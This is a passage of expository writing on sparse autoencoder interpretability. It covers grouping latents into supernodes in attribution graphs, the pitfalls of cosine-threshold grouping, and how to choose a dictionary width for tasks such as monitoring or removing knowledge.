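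A researcher can also leave the dictionary as it is and group latents when explaining a particular behaviour. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, trace how latents from a related kind of dictionary affect one another and the output on a single prompt. Many of these latents seem to have similar roles, so the researchers group them by hand into "supernodes". In a graph for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one supernode contains latents related to Texas.

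Grouping by prompt fits the definition of role equivalence well, because that definition also depends on the inputs. Two Texas latents might have the same role in a question about state capitals and different roles in a question about Texan cooking. A single merged latent would lose this difference.

The weakness is that the person drawing the graph decides which latents belong together, usually from their labels and connections. Suppressing a whole supernode shows that the group affects the output, but the output could change in the same way even if the members had different roles. Swapping the members for one another would test the grouping. If the model still answers "Austin" with nearly the same probability whichever Texas latent is active, the group is justified for that prompt.

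An automatic rule would make the grouping repeatable but not necessarily correct. For example, the cosine threshold that Leask and colleagues used for stitching can link latents in chains. If three directions in a plane are spaced 40° apart, each neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.77 and passes a threshold of 0.7. Grouping all linked latents would then put the first and third directions together, although their cosine is only 0.17. Someone still has to choose the threshold and decide whether latents connected only through a chain belong in the same group.

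### Choosing a width for the task

Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths to see which suits the task, rather than searching for one correct width. The best argument is that different uses need different distinctions. Someone monitoring a model for any mention of weapons needs a general latent that activates on every such mention, while someone removing the model's knowledge of one pathogen needs a latent specific enough to remove without affecting the rest of its knowledge of biology. Even if a network had a definite set of finest distinctions, a dictionary that listed them all would be inconvenient for the person monitoring weapons.

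This approach also makes claims easier to check. An experiment can refute the claim that a particular width removes the pathogen with the least damage to other answers, but there is no agreed test for having found all of a network's features. Role equivalence requires choosing an output, a set of inputs and a tolerance, and the task fixes the first two and often suggests the third.

Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not show which width to use for a given task. Trying several widths and picking the one with the best score tends to overstate how good it is. If eight SAEs are equally good and their scores have normally distributed noise, the best score will on average be about 1.4 standard deviations too high, so researchers should confirm their choice on new data.

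A more serious problem is that scoring a task usually requires labelled examples. Martin-Linares and Ling report that, according to SAEBench, simple classifiers trained directly on activations often match or beat SAE latents when labels are available. The clearest advantage of SAEs is in finding concepts that nobody thought to label, and for that use there may be no score to guide the choice of width.

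The best reason to hope for one correct level of detail is that someone searching a model for unexpected concepts cannot adjust the dictionary to a concept they have not thought of. They would want a list that does not depend on how it will be used. There is some evidence that networks could supply parts of such a list, since many common features persist across dictionary widths and Llama's later layers seem to treat the days of the week as seven categories. The failures of ordinary SAEs are only weak evidence against a single correct level. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a simple change to the loss greatly reduced problems that had seemed fundamental, and other changes might bring dictionaries closer to the distinctions that networks use.

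A correct description could have several levels, as in a tree where "dog" and "labrador" both appear because different parts of the network respond to each. One tree would suit many tasks, but it would still need a rule for where the branches end. Tree SAEs currently use a minimum frequency, giving no new children to a latent that fires on fewer than one token in 50,000.
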